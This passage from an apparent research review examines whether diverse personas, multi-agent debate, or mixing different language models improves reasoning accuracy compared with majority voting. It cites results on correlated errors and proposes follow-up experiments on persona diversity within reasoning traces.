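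Recent simulations with several AI agents already use such designs. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) includes an experiment that keeps the average of every trait at the midpoint and changes only how widely the agents differ. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) uses the same tasks for groups whose agents differ in model, behaviour, or both. The same approach would work for fine-tuning dialogues.

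Researchers would also have to check that the differences survive training. A model trained on 500 dialogues featuring a critic and a planner might still write in one voice once it is rewarded only for correct answers. The judge could profile the traces at regular intervals without knowing which condition they came from. A second measurement could use the method of *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which tracks how active several persona directions are at each step of a model's reasoning. This would reduce the dependence on words like "wait" and "but" in the judge's prompt.

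The experiment would need repeated runs because the effect of diversity could be much smaller than the ten-point gap between dialogues and monologues. Suppose that accuracy at step 40 varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two conditions at the usual 5% significance level, one would need about 16 runs of each:

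$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{5}{5}\right)^2 \approx 16$$

Six conditions would take 96 runs, which is a lot but feasible with 3-billion-parameter models and 250 training steps. A first step that needs less compute would be to shuffle the persona descriptions in the existing dialogues, so that the mathematician gets the fashion designer's lines and vice versa. If models learned just as fast from the shuffled dialogues, it wouldn't matter whether a speaker's description fits what that speaker contributes.

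## Other experiments on whether diverse personas improve answers

Other researchers have varied personas directly and measured the effect on accuracy. A persona is a character or role assigned to a model in its prompt, such as an expert in maths. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models in more than 5,500 runs. Personas lowered accuracy, but less in teams with varied personas than in teams with similar ones.

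Most of this research uses separate copies of a model that exchange answers, which is quite different from a reasoning trace. The closest equivalent to a trace is a single text in which one model plays several characters.

### One model playing several characters

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, introduced this method as "solo performance prompting". The prompt tells the model to name the participants it needs for a task and to have each one contribute what they know. A leader then drafts an answer, and the others criticise it until everyone is satisfied. GPT-4 got these scores, in per cent:

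| Prompt | Story containing 5 trivia answers | Story containing 10 trivia answers | Word-guessing game | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| Draft, criticise, revise | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Several personas | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

With GPT-4, the persona method scored highest on every task, but two weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-13b-chat, showed no such benefit. The gains were clearest on trivia. In one example, a "Jay Chou fan" persona recalls the last song on the singer's second album before the leader persona starts the story. GPT-4 already had this knowledge, so the method seems to help a model use what it has learned.

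The personas may not have been necessary for that. With them, GPT-4 wrote down the facts before starting the story, while the step-by-step prompt called for a plan. A better control would have the model answer each trivia question first and then write the story, without personas. On the logic puzzles, the task most like those in the January 2026 study, personas beat step-by-step reasoning by 2.5 percentage points, or five puzzles out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

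A newer paper, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looks for several roles inside a trace without asking the model to play any. It finds a direction in the model's activity for each of eight roles, including planner, explorer, solver and verifier, and tracks these directions while three reasoning models and one instruction-tuned model answer MMLU-Pro questions. When a judge model labelled each paragraph with a role, exploration appeared in the middle of the reasoning models' traces but was almost absent from the instruction-tuned model's. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that reasoning models write in more distinct roles.

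The link to correct answers is much weaker. The activity of the eight roles helped predict whether an answer was right, but random directions helped about as much. In a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the strongest predictor was the "monitor", which tracks progress and detects confusion. If it was still active at the end of a trace, the answer was more likely to be wrong. This may be a symptom of failure, since a model that is stuck probably keeps monitoring itself.

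Steering the models towards roles in the paragraphs where those roles predicted success had mixed results. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.5% in the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and also rose in two others, but it fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. The eight role directions inside the models also overlap. They amount to only about two to four independent ones, and solver and verifier are especially similar. Two voices that look different to a judge could therefore come from nearly the same internal state.

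### One model playing one expert

Recent tests show little sign that playing the right expert improves a model's answers, though one might expect it to if varied expertise improves a reasoning trace.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly said that only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3, but with a maths expert persona it counted nine. Expert personas improved writing, formatting and the refusal of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into a mode for following instructions, which interferes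 with recalling facts.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to experts. Across nine instruction-tuned models and 27 tasks, expert personas had a positive or non-significant effect in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But the choice of expert made little difference. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points on average with each step from an expert unrelated to the task, to a related one, to one who matched it. Replacing a historian with a mathematician for a maths problem would therefore gain about 0.4 points.

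Irrelevant details sometimes had much larger effects. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour reduced accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The typical harm is smaller, because the measure takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours. Still, the result shows that a persona can change a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to expertise.

These results only partly apply to reasoning traces, because a prompt imposes one persona on the whole answer, whereas a reasoning model can change roles as the problem requires. The most relevant evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who tested two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Every persona raised the models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, and a random persona did about as well as an expert matched to the task. A judge model gave these scores, so they may partly reflect style, but they suggest that the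 models benefited from the extra text rather than the named expertise.

### Debate against voting

In a multi-agent debate, several agents (separate runs of a language model) answer a question independently. They then read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, and the most common final answer is selected. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the fair comparison is with a vote over nine independent answers.

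Ferreira and colleagues made this comparison with models ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, on 100 problems per task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with varied personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
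| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four tasks, but it never reliably beat the vote, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens. The discussions corrected more answers than they spoiled (7.6% versus 4.0%), but using the computation to generate independent answers worked equally well.

A technical fault at first made debate look worse than it was. Some transcripts grew so long that the models had no room left to answer, and the scoring counted the empty answers as wrong. In one comparison, correcting this reduced debate's average deficit from 1.84 points to 0.06.

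Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Debate or Vote*, using five agents and seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy was 72.1% for one agent and 73.8% for the best form of debate. A vote on the agents' first answers used fewer answers than the debates and reached 76.9%.

They explain this with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers. Each time the agent sees another agent choose an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. Suppose that every agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each believes the right answer with probability 3/5. Among five answers from such agents, three will be right on average. The updated belief is then, on average:

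$$\frac{3+3}{5+5} = \frac{3}{5}$$

A particular debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average debates do neither. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The result assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with another theory, in which agents treat one another's answers as evidence about an underlying concept and debate can beat a vote under certain conditions.

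In practice, debate between agents sometimes does better than a vote. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer product attributes that a listing implies but doesn't state. With ten model calls for each method, debate between two agents reached 87.9% and a vote reached 86.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average advantage for debate, whose many wins and losses mostly cancel out.

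### Identical models with different personas

Ferreira and colleagues' most useful experiment for the question of diversity varied how much the personas in a team differ. They took 50 unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and converted each description into a vector using the debating model itself. They then measured a team's diversity by the determinant of the table of cosine similarities between its personas. If each pair in a team of three has the same cosine *c*, the determinant is:

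$$D = (1-c)^2(1+2c)$$

This gives 1 for three unrelated personas, 0.5 when *c* is 0.5, and 0.028 when *c* is 0.9. For every model, they built eleven teams, from the least diverse to the most. Compared with a debate without personas, the two extremes changed accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

| Task | Most similar personas | Most varied personas |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
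| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |

Most of the loss of accuracy therefore comes from using a persona at all, and varying the personas recovers part of it. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a character takes up capacity that small models need for the problem. The loss was smaller in more capable models. With Llama-4-Scout, the largest, varied personas scored higher than the vote on MMLU, 87% to 83%, but this is weak evidence because there were only 100 questions. Much stronger models might benefit from personas that these models could not use well.

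Teams with more varied personas did not disagree more in their first answers, so varied descriptions don't guarantee varied answers. The January 2026 study uses such descriptions to measure expertise.

The experiment is weaker evidence about sensible divisions of labour, because a Zen master has no obvious use in a maths problem. Choi and colleagues chose more suitable personas. On questions about professional medicine, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after debate, compared with 80.5% for the same form of debate without personas. Its vote before any debate also scored higher, at 82.4% compared with 79.4% without personas. On school maths, a team that included a mathematician and a lawyer did no better than a team without personas. Its vote scored 93.7%, compared with 94.0% without personas, and its score fell to 80.3% after two rounds of debate. Suitable personas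 may therefore help with some kinds of question, but one small gain in medicine doesn't establish a general rule.

### Different models in one group

Separate models can have different knowledge, but a mixed group may also include weak members. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's vote on its first answers with its vote after two rounds of debate. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after debate for five of the ten groups.

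| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6, 74.8 | 81.4, 82.2 | 94.0, 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0, 58.6 | 61.6, 57.8 | 87.6, 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4, 39.4 | 33.6, 24.4 | 43.6, 46.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2, 50.2 | 51.8, 43.6 | 82.6, 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6, 65.4 | 57.8, 63.4 | 86.8, 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA in all ten groups, although several of the drops are within the margin of error. It raised accuracy on GSM8K in six. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often gave up correct answers after reading the others' reasoning, because they tended to agree with mistakes they should have challenged. Groups of identical models did this too, so variety can't be the only cause. Debate raised the MMLU accuracy of the group with one of each model by 5.6 points to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

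Ferreira and colleagues compared debates within 80 mixed teams of three models with votes by the same models, using the same number of answers. The debates averaged 88.4% accuracy and the votes 89.4%. Accuracy depended mainly on how strong the models were. Teams of strong models averaged 93.7% and teams of weak ones 75.6%.

Mixing models helped some of the weaker teams. In 19 cases, a team beat its best member by at least 10 points, but votes by the same models did even better in those cases. The benefit came from combining answers that different models had reached separately.

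### How correlated errors limit a vote

A vote can correct an error only if most of the other voters don't share it. For *N* voters whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number of independent votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The same source measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among answers from one model. The table shows that extra voters add little in that range.

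| Correlation | Effective votes from 3 | Effective votes from 15 | Limit with unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.53 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the vote and compares a group with shared errors to an echo chamber.

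Correlation arises even when the agents never communicate, because some questions consistently mislead a model. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 60% of questions and a 10% chance on the rest, where it keeps giving the same wrong answer. A single attempt is right 58% of the time, and voting over more attempts can't raise that above about 60%. The correlation between attempts is 0.63. If the model instead had a 58% chance on every question and its attempts were independent, a vote over nine attempts would be right about 69% of the time, and a vote over enough attempts would almost always be right.

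Using different models doesn't necessarily produce different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, although random choices among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

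*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

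Choosing models whose errors differ helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected 200 groups of models using a measure of how differently their members produce answers, then compared them with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. On MMLU-Pro, they gave about 0.9 more correct answers per 100 questions. Because the comparison adjusts for ability, this is some of the clearest evidence that diversity itself can help, though the study tested separate models rather than voices from one model.

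### Recognising the right answer

The gap between 98.4% and 84.3% on Colombian law shows that different answers aren't enough, because someone has to recognise which one is right. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this recognition could help by changing their debates so that an agent that gave the correct answer kept it. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with about 71% in ordinary debates and 76.9% for a vote. The 82.9% is an upper bound, since the experimenters used the answer key to identify correct answers, so lucky guesses were kept too. More realistic versions, in which agents tended to keep or copy the majority's answer, beat ordinary debate but not the vote.

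*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* replaces the answer key with information about which agents are competent. Its agents come from four model families. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after discussion.

| Group | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Different ways of reasoning | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Both differences | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
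| Most influence for competent agents | +3.5 | +5.0 | +0.1 |
| Most influence for weak agents | −2.8 | −5.4 | −0.8 |

On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, which agents had influence mattered more than how varied the agents were. On GPQA's difficult science questions, even giving the competent agents more influence made practically no difference. The agents also gave weak or incorrect evidence more weight when it came from a high-status source, so errors from a source with an undeserved reputation could spread through the group.

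### Voices that share weights and text

The benefits of mixing models are the least likely to carry over to a reasoning trace, because its voices all come from one set of weights and none comes from a more competent model than the others. Even separate answers from one model have highly correlated errors.

A trace also lacks independent first answers, since each voice is generated with all the earlier text in view. In Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange of answers and then stayed flat through five rounds. This may be because agents gain less from each other once they have all read the same text. If so, the voices in a trace have this disadvantage almost from the start.

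Researchers could measure how much reading a whole reasoning trace hurts a model's ability to check an answer. They would stop the trace when it proposes an answer. One copy of the model would check the answer after reading the whole trace, and another would see only the problem and the proposed answer. If the second copy caught more errors, reading the shared text would be making the model worse at checking.

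The disappointing debate results don't rule out that different voices in a trace are useful. Most of these debates used models that hadn't been specifically trained to argue with one another, whereas reinforcement learning may teach a reasoning model when to question a step and when to accept it. In their experiments, Ferreira and colleagues got the best results by having a single model reason at length and taking a vote over several attempts. This supports using long traces, but it doesn't show that varied personalities within them help.

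Some problems also let a model recognise the right answer without outside help. In Countdown, simple arithmetic shows whether an attempt reaches the target, so a failed idea wastes only time. A multiple-choice chemistry question in GPQA has no such check, and a confident objection can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If varied voices help mainly by producing more candidates, they should help more on Countdown than on GPQA. Running one reasoning model repeatedly on both kinds of problem would test this prediction.
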